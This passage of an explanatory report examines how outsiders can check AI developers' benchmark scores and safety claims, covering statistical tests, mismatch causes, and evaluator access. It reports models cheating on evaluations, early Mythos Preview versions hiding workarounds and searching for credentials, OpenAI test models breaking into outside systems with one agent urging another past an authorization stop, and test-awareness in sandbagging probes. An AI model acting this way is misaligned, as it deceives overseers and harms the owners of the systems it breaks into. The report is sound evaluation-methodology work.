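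The lower figure is wrong because the 240 answers aren't independent. A model that can't solve a question will tend to fail it all eight times, so eight failures are little more informative than one. Miller recommends averaging the attempts at each question first, then calculating the standard error from the 30 averages. Miller found a similar problem in DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Mavrin's interval for AIME, 87.5% to 95.0%, is about as narrow as 200 independent answers would give. It may be too narrow if the bootstrap resampled single answers instead of whole questions.

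Extra attempts also have diminishing returns. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, a second attempt cuts the variance of the score by a third and four attempts cut it by half. More attempts can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. That remaining variance matters for a claim about general mathematical ability, but much less for checking whether OpenAI's score on these 30 questions was right.

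### Comparing the results task by task

A *paired* test compares the two runs on each task instead of comparing their totals. McNemar's test does this for pass/fail results, ignoring tasks on which the runs agree. Let b be the number of tasks that only the first run solved, and c the number that only the second run solved. If neither setup is better, each of these b + c tasks is equally likely to have been solved by either run, and the p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

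Suppose a developer reports solving 327 of 500 tasks (65.4%), and an outsider solves 302 (60.4%). Suppose also that the two runs differ on 65 tasks, or 13%, which was the median for reruns of the hard tasks in Liu and Han's comparison of coding harnesses. The developer's run must then have solved 45 of those 65 tasks, and the outsider's run the other 20.

| | With the two totals only | With results for each task |
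|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the 5-point gap | 3.1 points | 1.6 points |
| 95% interval for the gap | −1.0 to +11.0 | +1.9 to +8.1 |
| p-value | 0.10 | 0.003 |

The outsider could not rule out chance as the explanation for the gap from the totals alone, but the results for each task make chance unlikely.

The developer has to publish its results for each task, but the list needs only the task names and whether each attempt passed, which reveals nothing about the harness. For gpt-oss-20b, such a list would also have shown which 23 tasks OpenAI left out. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for running paired tests on results of this kind, so outsiders don't need to write their own.

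A stable overall score can hide varying results on individual tests. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports five runs of GLM-5.1 with the same setup, in which the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Of 32 test points, the model passed 15 every time and failed one every time, while results on the other 16 varied between runs. If a developer publishes just one attempt per task, an outsider can't tell which tasks have unstable results.

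#### Too few tasks to find a difference

Even a paired test needs enough tasks on which the two runs disagree. On Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks, two runs typically disagreed on about six. If all six favoured the same harness, the p-value would be 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03, barely significant. With only five disagreements, all favouring the same harness, it would be 0.06. At that rate of disagreement, a test on 45 tasks detects a gap of 13 points only about half the time, and no gap is large enough for it to detect four times in five. With 445 tasks, it detects a gap of about 5 points four times in five.

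A significant result can also be a fluke. When Liu and Han first ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger task set, their three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, and the gap was significant even after correcting for multiple comparisons. Over both runs, the gap shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer significant. Someone who had seen only the second run would have reported a harness effect.

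#### Showing that two results agree

A test on 45 tasks would miss most differences, so failing to find one doesn't show that two results agree. In an *equivalence test*, the outsider has to show that they do. The outsider chooses a bound, the largest gap that wouldn't matter for the claim, and then checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that bound in either direction. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method tests each end separately at the 5% level.

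The outsider should choose the bound before seeing the results, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does when measuring changes in model behaviour. Liu and Han began with a bound of 10 points and tightened it to 5 after running the larger task set. This is less worrying than loosening the bound, because it made their test stricter, but they already knew what the data could support when they made the change.

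OpenAI published only total scores, so the 90% interval for the difference between Mavrin's result and OpenAI's runs from −5.4 to +4.8 points, just outside the bound of ±5. If OpenAI had published its results for each task, and the two runs had disagreed on 13% of tasks, the same two scores would have given an interval of about −3.0 to +2.4, well within the bound.

### Finding the cause of a mismatch

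When two scores differ by more than chance allows, exaggeration by the developer is possible but isn't the best first guess. Epoch AI compared developers' own scores on GPQA-Diamond with its own runs and found that most agreed closely. That test needs hardly any harness, so agreement will be less common on agent tests. That leaves many innocent causes to check. The following order begins with the ones that would make the later checks pointless:

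1. *Model version.* Compare exact identifiers, and find out whether the developer tested a preview or a specially tuned version. If the models differ, no repair to the harness will settle the matter.
2. *Service provider.* Several companies may serve the same open-weight model, with different results. Epoch AI found that some cut responses short or had lower token limits than they advertised. Amazon's service did not receive the reasoning-effort setting that Epoch had sent through an intermediary, so gpt-oss-120b performed the same at all three levels. The connection matters too. MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on one agent benchmark between its own API and the common Chat Completions format. A run on a public benchmark through the developer's own service gives a reference score.
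3. *Sampling settings.* On one harness, Bjarnason and colleagues got 31.4% from DeepSWE-preview at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Devstral-2 scored about the same at both settings. Small changes need a rerun before anyone blames the settings. Epoch's spread of 74% to 80% on GPQA-Diamond, for example, was not statistically significant, because the test has only 198 questions and scores varied about as much when nothing changed.
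4. *Task subset.* Compare the number of tasks and the release. If the developer left some out, work out a range for the full set, as with gpt-oss-20b.
5. *Infrastructure faults.* Find out how each side scored attempts that ended in a server error or timeout. At high reasoning effort, OpenAI's o3 returned answers to only 37 of 100 tasks on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, and 82% of those were right. Counting the missing answers as failures would give about 30%. ARC Prize published neither figure as an official score, because the answers that came back first were more often correct.
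6. *Harness and budget.* Change one feature at a time and rerun the same tasks. A budget that was once generous may also have become too small. Epoch raised its token limit tenfold on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, after newer models kept reaching the old one.
7. *Grader.* Grade the saved answers again with the other side's grader, if it is available. This doesn't require running the model again. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a grader fault on one of the benchmark's hardest problems that had cost several OpenAI models a correct answer. With 48 problems in the private set, one answer is worth about 2 points.

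Several causes may contribute to the gap between the two results, and their effects can cancel. An outsider who finds one plausible cause should therefore correct it and measure the score again before claiming to have explained the gap.

### One set of attempts, three results

A grader's rules can also change a result far more than any fault in the grader. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to estimate its time horizon, the human working time of tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its ReAct harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed the hidden tests.

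METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways from the same attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three rows used the same model, harness and budget, but the last result is at least 24 times the first. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, 11.3 hours puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

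Each of the three rules affects the estimate. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, so it may underestimate what the model can do. Counting it as a success credits the model for a skill the task wasn't meant to measure. Discarding the attempt left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

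METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. If a second evaluator published a figure of 270 hours, it would not contradict METR's 11.3 hours, but the evaluator could learn this only by asking how METR had scored the cheating. The wording of prompts may also matter, because METR believes it affects how often a model cheats.

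### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known mismatch between a developer's score and an outsider's began in December 2024. A month earlier, Epoch AI had introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Models such as GPT-4 solved less than 2% of them, according to Epoch figures reported by Fortune (2025). On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had scored 25.2%, according to The Decoder.

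OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said o3 had scored over 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used a lot of computing on each problem. Dataconomy (2025), which quotes him, adds that OpenAI's published results also included a lower score of about 10%. Most coverage focused on the higher score.

OpenAI's role in the benchmark became public on the same day. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch was still finalizing the holdout set when it published this explanation, so the December score could not have had that safeguard. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians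 had not known about the arrangement. An outsider looking at the 25.2% could not rule out that OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems, although access alone doesn't show that it did.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch published its own result of about 10% on 18 April. OpenAI's score was 15 points higher. If OpenAI's score came from 180 problems and Epoch's from 290, the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points, so chance can't account for the gap.

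Epoch suggested three possible explanations: OpenAI might have used a stronger internal harness, used more computing, or tested a different set of problems. Epoch ran 290 problems, while an earlier version of the benchmark had 180. The choice of problems probably can't explain everything. A score of 10% on 290 problems means o3 solved 29. Suppose all 29 were among the earlier 180, and that o3 had also solved the 10 problems Epoch had since made public, all of them also from the 180. Its score on the 180 would still have been 22%.

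ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gave another cause four days later. OpenAI had confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the December preview, tuned for chat and other products, and that customers would not get the preview's level of compute. The preview had scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 with low compute and 88% with high compute. The released model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium.

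A single model can produce such a gap. Elliot Glazer of Epoch pointed out that OpenAI's announcement of the smaller o3-mini also gave two scores, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. Epoch measured 11% for o3-mini at high effort. Glazer didn't know what the higher scores meant, but listed extreme amounts of computing, tools, the harness and majority voting over many answers as possible explanations. The reasoning in the high-scoring o3-mini run was extremely long, which suggests computing was at least part of the cause.

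Outsiders could not measure how much each cause contributed, because they had neither the December model nor its harness. They also cannot compare the two scores with recent ones, because Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems in June 2026. OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark.

### Four verdicts

An outsider can report a comparison in one of four ways:

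| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The 90% interval for the difference lies inside a bound chosen in advance | gpt-oss-20b on SWE-bench Verified, if the bound had been 6 points |
| Explained difference | The scores differ by more than chance, and correcting a known cause removes the gap | GPT-5.6 Sol on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, where two memory settings raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3% |
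| Unexplained difference | The scores differ by more than chance, and the gap remains after every available check | The four SWE-bench Pro scores that Gupta and colleagues could not reach, unless an undisclosed setting accounts for them |
| Not testable | The model, tasks or settings are unavailable, or the test is too small to decide | o3's 25.2% on FrontierMath |

The verdict applies to the claim as the developer worded it. Epoch's result agrees with OpenAI's lower score for o3, so a customer could rely on the claim of about 10% even though nobody could test the claim of 25.2%. Calling a discrepancy "unexplained" does not accuse the developer of anything, since the cause may be a setting that only the developer can see.

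If an outsider ran GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0 and got 68%, OpenAI's reported score of 72.6% would still be "not testable", because OpenAI has not disclosed its settings and 82 tasks are probably too few to distinguish the two scores.

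## Judging safety claims that outsiders cannot test again

Many safety claims would get the fourth verdict, "not testable". The developer may withhold the tests because they would help an attacker, and may also withhold the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. An outsider can still judge whether the published evidence supports the conclusion. That conclusion is usually that a model can't or won't do something dangerous, and either is harder to establish than a score.

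### One success outweighs many failures

Let A be the set of harnesses and budgets that a capable user could afford. The capability that matters for safety is the best result in that set:

C(M) = the maximum of S(M, H, B, G) over all pairs (H, B) in A

Each test measures one pair. Apart from chance and grading errors, its score can't be higher than C(M), so one score above a danger threshold T shows that the model has crossed the threshold. A score below T gives only a lower bound on C(M). To show that C(M) is below T, the developer would have to show that every other pair in A also scores below T, including pairs with harnesses that nobody has built yet.

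Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can complete 30% of 200 simulated attacks, and that the model would get these scores:

| Harness | 10 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 18% | 24% |
| Keeps a summary of earlier steps | 26% | 38% |

A developer that ran only the minimal harness with the smaller budget would report 18% and place the model well below the threshold. Changing only the harness or only the budget would still leave the score below 30%, but a user who changed both would get 38%. The 95% interval around the 18% score runs only from about 13% to 23%, because it reflects chance variation in the tasks and doesn't include the effect of the choice of harness and budget.

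Larger budgets raised scores by up to 59% in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. If that gain is relative, it would lift a score of 19% to just over 30%. Even the result with the larger budget was only a lower bound. On OpenAI's own simulated networks, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness used compaction.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a case in which the harness determined whether a model passed a threshold. In one test, the model has to speed up a kernel, a low-level program for the chips that run AI models. Anthropic treats a 200-fold speed-up as equivalent to eight hours of work and a 300-fold speed-up as equivalent to 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 missed both thresholds in the standard harness, with a 190-fold speed-up, but passed both in an experimental one, with 427-fold. Its standard result was also lower than the 252-fold speed-up of the older Opus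 4.5. Anthropic lists only a standard result for Mythos Preview, 399-fold, so readers can't tell what it would have scored in the experimental harness.

Some earlier gaps were larger. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on an AI research test, based on a single attempt, then recalculated it as about 0.72 based on several. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, a version of Claude Sonnet scored 0.21 in Anthropic's test after scoring 0.51 in METR's, although Anthropic warned that the scores were not directly comparable. When other researchers repeated one set of Meta's cybersecurity tests with a better setup, performance rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's model still did not turn out to be dangerous, so a company can reach the right conclusion from a test that doesn't support it.

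Developers can strengthen a negative claim without proving it. A score that stays at 2% in several good harnesses as the budget grows tenfold is much better evidence than a 2% score from one run. The claim is also stronger if every score is far below the threshold.

A successful test result is evidence of capability only if the model did not cheat. Mythos Preview cheated in two of Anthropic's research tests in ways the company had not seen in those tests before. In one, it moved the computation outside the part of the program that the test timed. In the other, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded the trials it had flagged for such problems, and people checked every top score by hand.

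### Behaviour depends on the harness too

A claim about a model's behaviour is about what it will do in a particular setting, rather than the best it could do in any setting, so the relevant harness is the one the model will actually run in.

In July 2026, models in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls that isolated them and broke into some of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had run the models without its product safeguards to find out how capable they were. Afterwards, it built a test of how readily a model compromises systems outside its task. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, a model's propensity to do this can fall to less than 1% of its baseline when it runs with Codex's harness and system prompt instead of the lighter prompts that OpenAI uses for research models.

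OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, also gives a drop of more than 100-fold but names ChatGPT's harness and prompt, not Codex's. In the technical report, OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary. It gives the ratio but not the two rates, and it changed the harness and the prompt together, so an outsider can't tell which helped. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, add that the result applies to one evaluation and doesn't establish a general safety multiplier.

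The missing rates matter because a 100-fold drop can still leave the rate too high. If the model compromised outside systems in 10% of runs at baseline, the production harness would reduce the rate to 0.1%. Over 1,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one such incident would still be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without an incident, because the upper limit on the rate after n such runs is about 3/n.

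Even this calculation assumes that one run doesn't affect another. In July, agents with separate tasks influenced each other. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because it considered an action unauthorized, then went ahead after another agent told it to.

OpenAI also found that agents could become more likely to take part as their tasks got harder and they used more reasoning tokens. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorized message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. A test with easier tasks and a smaller token budget would probably have made the same models look much better behaved.

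Settings that bring out a model's best performance, such as large budgets and few safeguards, can also bring out its worst behaviour. OpenAI does not settle how outside evaluators should test behaviour, but it notes that a harness built for longer tasks may change which kinds of unintended behaviour they need to look for.

When Anthropic first deployed early versions of Mythos Preview internally, it did not know how risky they were. In rare cases, these versions searched for credentials or worked around restrictions to finish a task, and a few hid what they had done. The problems occurred in long sessions on networked computers, which Anthropic's automated behaviour tests had trouble imitating.

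A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, suggested to GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its release, to see whether it would underperform on purpose. The model still answered correctly. But OpenAI reports that in 52% of these samples the model's reasoning contained clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control samples. The correct answers are therefore weaker evidence of how the model would behave when it did not suspect a test.

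### What Anthropic disclosed about Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic published two long documents with Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The system card, at more than 240 pages, covers the model's tests. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers the danger that the model might take harmful actions on its own. Because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, Anthropic offered it only to partner organizations that use it to secure important software. Almost no one else could replicate the tests.

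Three of Anthropic's conclusions, and the evidence behind them:

| Conclusion | Main evidence | What most readers can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk from novel biological and chemical weapons | Expert ratings and a trial with ten biologists | The scenarios and the experts' sessions with the model |
| No dramatic acceleration of AI research | Anthropic's own experience of using the model | Internal work, interviews and survey answers |
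| Very low risk from misaligned actions, but higher than for earlier models | Behaviour tests, monitoring and security measures | Monitoring records and redacted passages |

Anthropic redacted parts of the risk update that it thought would help attackers or reveal too much commercially sensitive information. Its technical employees, including an internal stress-testing team, can read the full text, and Anthropic promised to show it to some external reviewers. It asks all of these reviewers to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate.

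One redaction affects an important step in Anthropic's safety argument for Mythos Preview. Anthropic reasons that earlier models showed no dangerous goals of their own during heavy use, and that Mythos Preview is similar enough to them for this record to count as evidence about it. Anthropic gives this reasoning less weight than before because the model is a bigger jump in ability than previous releases. A footnote marks content that Anthropic removed to protect intellectual property, so the public can't read its full case for the similarity.

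Anthropic splits the risk into the chance that the model attempts a harmful action and the chance that the attempt succeeds. The overall estimate is their product, but in its overview Anthropic gives only a verbal rating, "very low". Readers can't tell how much of that rating is based on the model's good behaviour and how much on the monitoring that would catch bad behaviour.

The argument also depends on Anthropic's tests being likely to have revealed any coherent harmful goals the model had. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies such risks, calls this the reliability of the assessment. In a blog post, Redwood describes current assessments as not yet critical, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any case. On that view, a weakness in the tests wouldn't overturn the conclusion for Mythos Preview, but it could for a more capable model.

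METR and Epoch AI were among the outside organizations that tested the model before its release, but in its section on research ability Anthropic reports only that it took the two groups' findings into account. It gives more detail on tests by other partners, whom it doesn't name. They tested an early snapshot, which was the first model to complete a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours. The snapshot failed on a simulated industrial network and found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox.

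Anthropic describes these results as lower bounds because performance was still improving at the token limit. It then treats the failure on the industrial network as evidence that the model's improvement was limited. The failure can't support that conclusion, since the model might have succeeded with a larger token budget.

Vishwarupe and colleagues list an evaluation by CETaS, a security research centre, as well as the UK AI Security Institute's. They chose Mythos Preview as their example because it comes from the most cooperative disclosure regime they could observe. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that partners had access to the model well before 7 April, so the discussion came later than company policy required.

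By September, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm by misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Do the results support the conclusion?

Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish descriptive claims, such as a score on a benchmark, from normative ones, such as "safe enough to release". To get from the first to the second, the developer has to explain why the score implies safety and what score would have implied danger.

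In their 2025 reports, developers mostly didn't explain how test results supported their safety conclusions, especially for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI concluded that o3 was close to the company's danger threshold for biological weapons but had not crossed it. o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI reported and scored near the maximum on the fourth, but OpenAI didn't explain why these results fell short of the threshold. Google DeepMind gave six multiple-choice scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them with human performance. Anthropic gave thresholds for many tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which ones mattered to its safety decision.

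The Mythos Preview card is better in this respect. For each biological test, Anthropic specifies what it would consider a notable result:

| Test | Notable result | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings of the model's help, from 0 to 4 | Known weapons: median of 2 or more. Novel weapons: a rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts | Median of 2, no rating of 4 |
| Biologists write a laboratory protocol with the model's help | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures on average, out of 18 | 4.3 |
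| Biologists plan a catastrophic scenario with the model's help | One plan that is credible, owes a lot to the model and goes beyond what earlier models achieved | None |
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.94 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.574 |

This table shows which results would have counted against the model. For novel weapons, the expert ratings and the planning trial both support Anthropic's conclusion. For known weapons, several results did count against the model. Anthropic says it is hard to be confident whether the model passes the known-weapons threshold, and it relies on safeguards to keep the risk very low. Outsiders therefore need evidence about the safeguards, because the capability tests no longer support a claim of safety.

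The thresholds need more explanation. In the protocol trial, any one of the 18 critical failures would ruin the procedure, so a protocol with an average of 1.8 failures would still not work. Anthropic justifies the threshold only by noting that the procedure is already published, which doesn't explain why it is 10% and not 5% or 20%. The groups were also small, with twelve people using Mythos Preview, ten using Opus 4.6, and six using only the internet.

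The definition of the danger was also flexible. Under Anthropic's policy, the test is whether a model can "significantly help" a team develop novel weapons. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview and many other models already meet this test if it is read literally, because they make people more productive in general. It therefore used a stricter reading, closer to constant access to a world-leading expert, and expects to revise the policy's wording. Its conclusion depends on this stricter reading, which may be sensible.

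Anthropic's explanation is weakest for AI research. Mythos Preview did so well on the automated tests that they could no longer show it was below the threshold, and Anthropic did not use them for its decision. It relied mainly on a qualitative judgment by its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who makes the final determination. The company considers this judgment informed but concedes that its basis is "inherently difficult" to make clear to others. It published a few examples of failures to illustrate the model's limits. In one, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as "NEW BEST". Claude searched for and summarized these examples, and people vetted them.

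### How Anthropic measured its own research speed-up

The research threshold concerns a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Anthropic would consider it crossed if AI compressed two years of progress into one, or if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Outsiders can test how well a model does research tasks, but only Anthropic has the data to measure how much the model speeds up the company's work.

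Anthropic first surveyed 18 people. One thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on its harness. Anthropic didn't discuss the question with respondents this time, but it suspects that doing so would lower these numbers, as it did for the previous model. Those four estimates also depend on a harness that didn't exist yet.

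Anthropic then looked for acceleration in its models' results. Its method, adapted from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, combines many benchmark scores into one number per model. Anthropic fitted one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, then divided the later slope by the earlier. A ratio of 2 means capability is rising twice as fast as before. The result was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the second line began. Anyone can apply the method to public scores, but Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and a different selection could have changed the result.

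The measured acceleration could therefore have been more than twofold. Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that AI assistance did not cause an acceleration of that size:

- People who worked on the main advances said in interviews that AI models had given them no significant help.
- The trend reflects the work of earlier models, because Mythos Preview had not yet contributed to a successor.
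- Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI, but progress also depends on computing power.
- Several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution shrank when Anthropic looked into them.

The first reason is the most direct evidence, but Anthropic says it is also the hardest to substantiate in public because the research details are sensitive. The second is sound but limits what the measurement can show, since a change that Mythos Preview causes would appear only in later models. Anthropic acknowledges that following up only positive claims introduced some selection bias into the fourth.

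The third reason depends on an elasticity, ε, that Anthropic doesn't give. Suppose that making researchers u times as productive multiplies progress by u^ε, where ε is smaller when computing power is the main bottleneck. Anthropic estimates that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed, or about a 40-fold gain. This implies an ε of about 0.19, so the observed fourfold gain would multiply progress by about 1.3. If ε were 0.5, the same gain would double progress and reach the threshold, so the conclusion could be wrong even if the staff survey were exactly right.

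The outside evidence concerns the model's ability, not its effect on Anthropic's pace. A partner gave an early snapshot of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem with five key insights. It rediscovered four, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The partner estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find, test and implement those four. Testing time was limited, so the result is another lower bound, but the problem was also unusually easy to check and may have suited AI better than most research does.

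Vishwarupe and colleagues would not let a claim support a conclusion such as "below threshold" if nobody outside the company could review its evidence, even in confidence. Anthropic has given external reviewers additional detail about the research behind the acceleration, so the rule may not exclude its claim. Other readers have to rely on what those reviewers report.

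## Verifying a claim while the tools stay private

One of four ways to check a claim without publishing the harness is to show the evidence to selected reviewers, as Anthropic did with its research on acceleration.

| Method | Who sees what | What it can establish | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Selected reviewers see models, records or staff in confidence | Whether the private evidence supports the developer's conclusion | The developer limits access or removes evidence from the published report |
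| Private test set | The benchmark's owner sees the tasks and answers | A score on tasks the model is unlikely to have seen | Nobody else can look for faulty tasks, and the owner can't see what runs behind the API |
| Checkable output | Everyone sees the finished product, such as a proof | That the product is correct | The attempts, cost and human help behind it stay hidden |
| Attested run | Everyone sees a signed or cryptographic record of the test | That a particular model and program produced the score | The program may be a bad test |

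### What outside evaluators need

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides an evaluator's access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time.

With *black-box* access to the model, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the output. This access may also include the model's raw reasoning, or a version of the model that the developer hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests. *Grey-box* access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next token, and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model. If a model gives the right answer with a probability of 0.3, the evaluator can read that number instead of estimating it from many attempts. *White-box* access covers all the model's internal calculations, which can reveal abilities that prompting misses.

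The researchers combine these with three amounts of information to define three access levels:

| Level | Model access | Information | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

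When a score depends on a private harness, the amount of information the evaluator receives matters most. At the minimal level, the evaluator gets the system prompt and learns which tools and permissions the model has. The substantial level adds tool configurations, sampling settings and a description of the developer's test methods. The developer explains how its harness builds prompts and manages the loop, and shares its full internal test reports, only at the comprehensive level. An evaluator with AL2 access could therefore fine-tune the model and still be unable to reproduce the developer's score.

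With minimal disclosure, a developer may only answer yes or no to questions about its own results. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones. This rules out an outright contradiction but doesn't show how closely the results agreed.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't build their own harness or rerun failed tests. But given more time, evaluators may end up testing a version that the developer changes before release.

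Access also affects which claims an evaluator can publish. OpenAI supplied the malicious requests for the institute's jailbreak test of GPT-5.5, so the result doesn't show how the safeguards handle other requests.

Charnock and colleagues based their three proposed levels on earlier research and discussions with experts, but did not compare how many problems evaluators find at each level. They acknowledge that deeper access carries risks for the developer, since token probabilities can reveal part of a model's architecture. They think developers can limit these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, having evaluators work on site, and logging what the evaluators do.

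### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. The four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw reasoning. METR stated that, apart from redactions noted in the report, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

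In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, drawing partly on private material from an earlier review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists that material: five passages missing from a public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the February report, so it published both its original review and an updated one, and explained the differences. Readers who see only a final version can't tell whether discussions with the developer changed the verdict.

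METR then examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the question outsiders could not test for Mythos Preview. It studied internal data and interviewed employees from mid-August to late October. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that much of the speedup came from AI.

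The private evidence led METR to disagree with part of Anthropic's published account. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. METR also concluded that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration, which a reader with only that version could not have discovered.

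Readers can't check METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The assessment also warns that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer might have reached a different estimate.

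Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too. These are reasons to keep the evidence from the public, but not from a second evaluator, who could test METR's interpretation under the same confidentiality terms.

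### Who pays, and who approves the report

METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it uses model access and tokens from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for evaluations, research and engineering. An evaluator can therefore depend on a developer without receiving money from it.

More than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organizations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have full editorial control, not be owned by an AI company, do no other significant business with the companies they assess, and receive no payment that depends on the findings. These conditions still allow a flat fee, so an evaluator who hopes for another contract may hesitate to publish bad news. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at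 Brown University, asks who would pay for the work.

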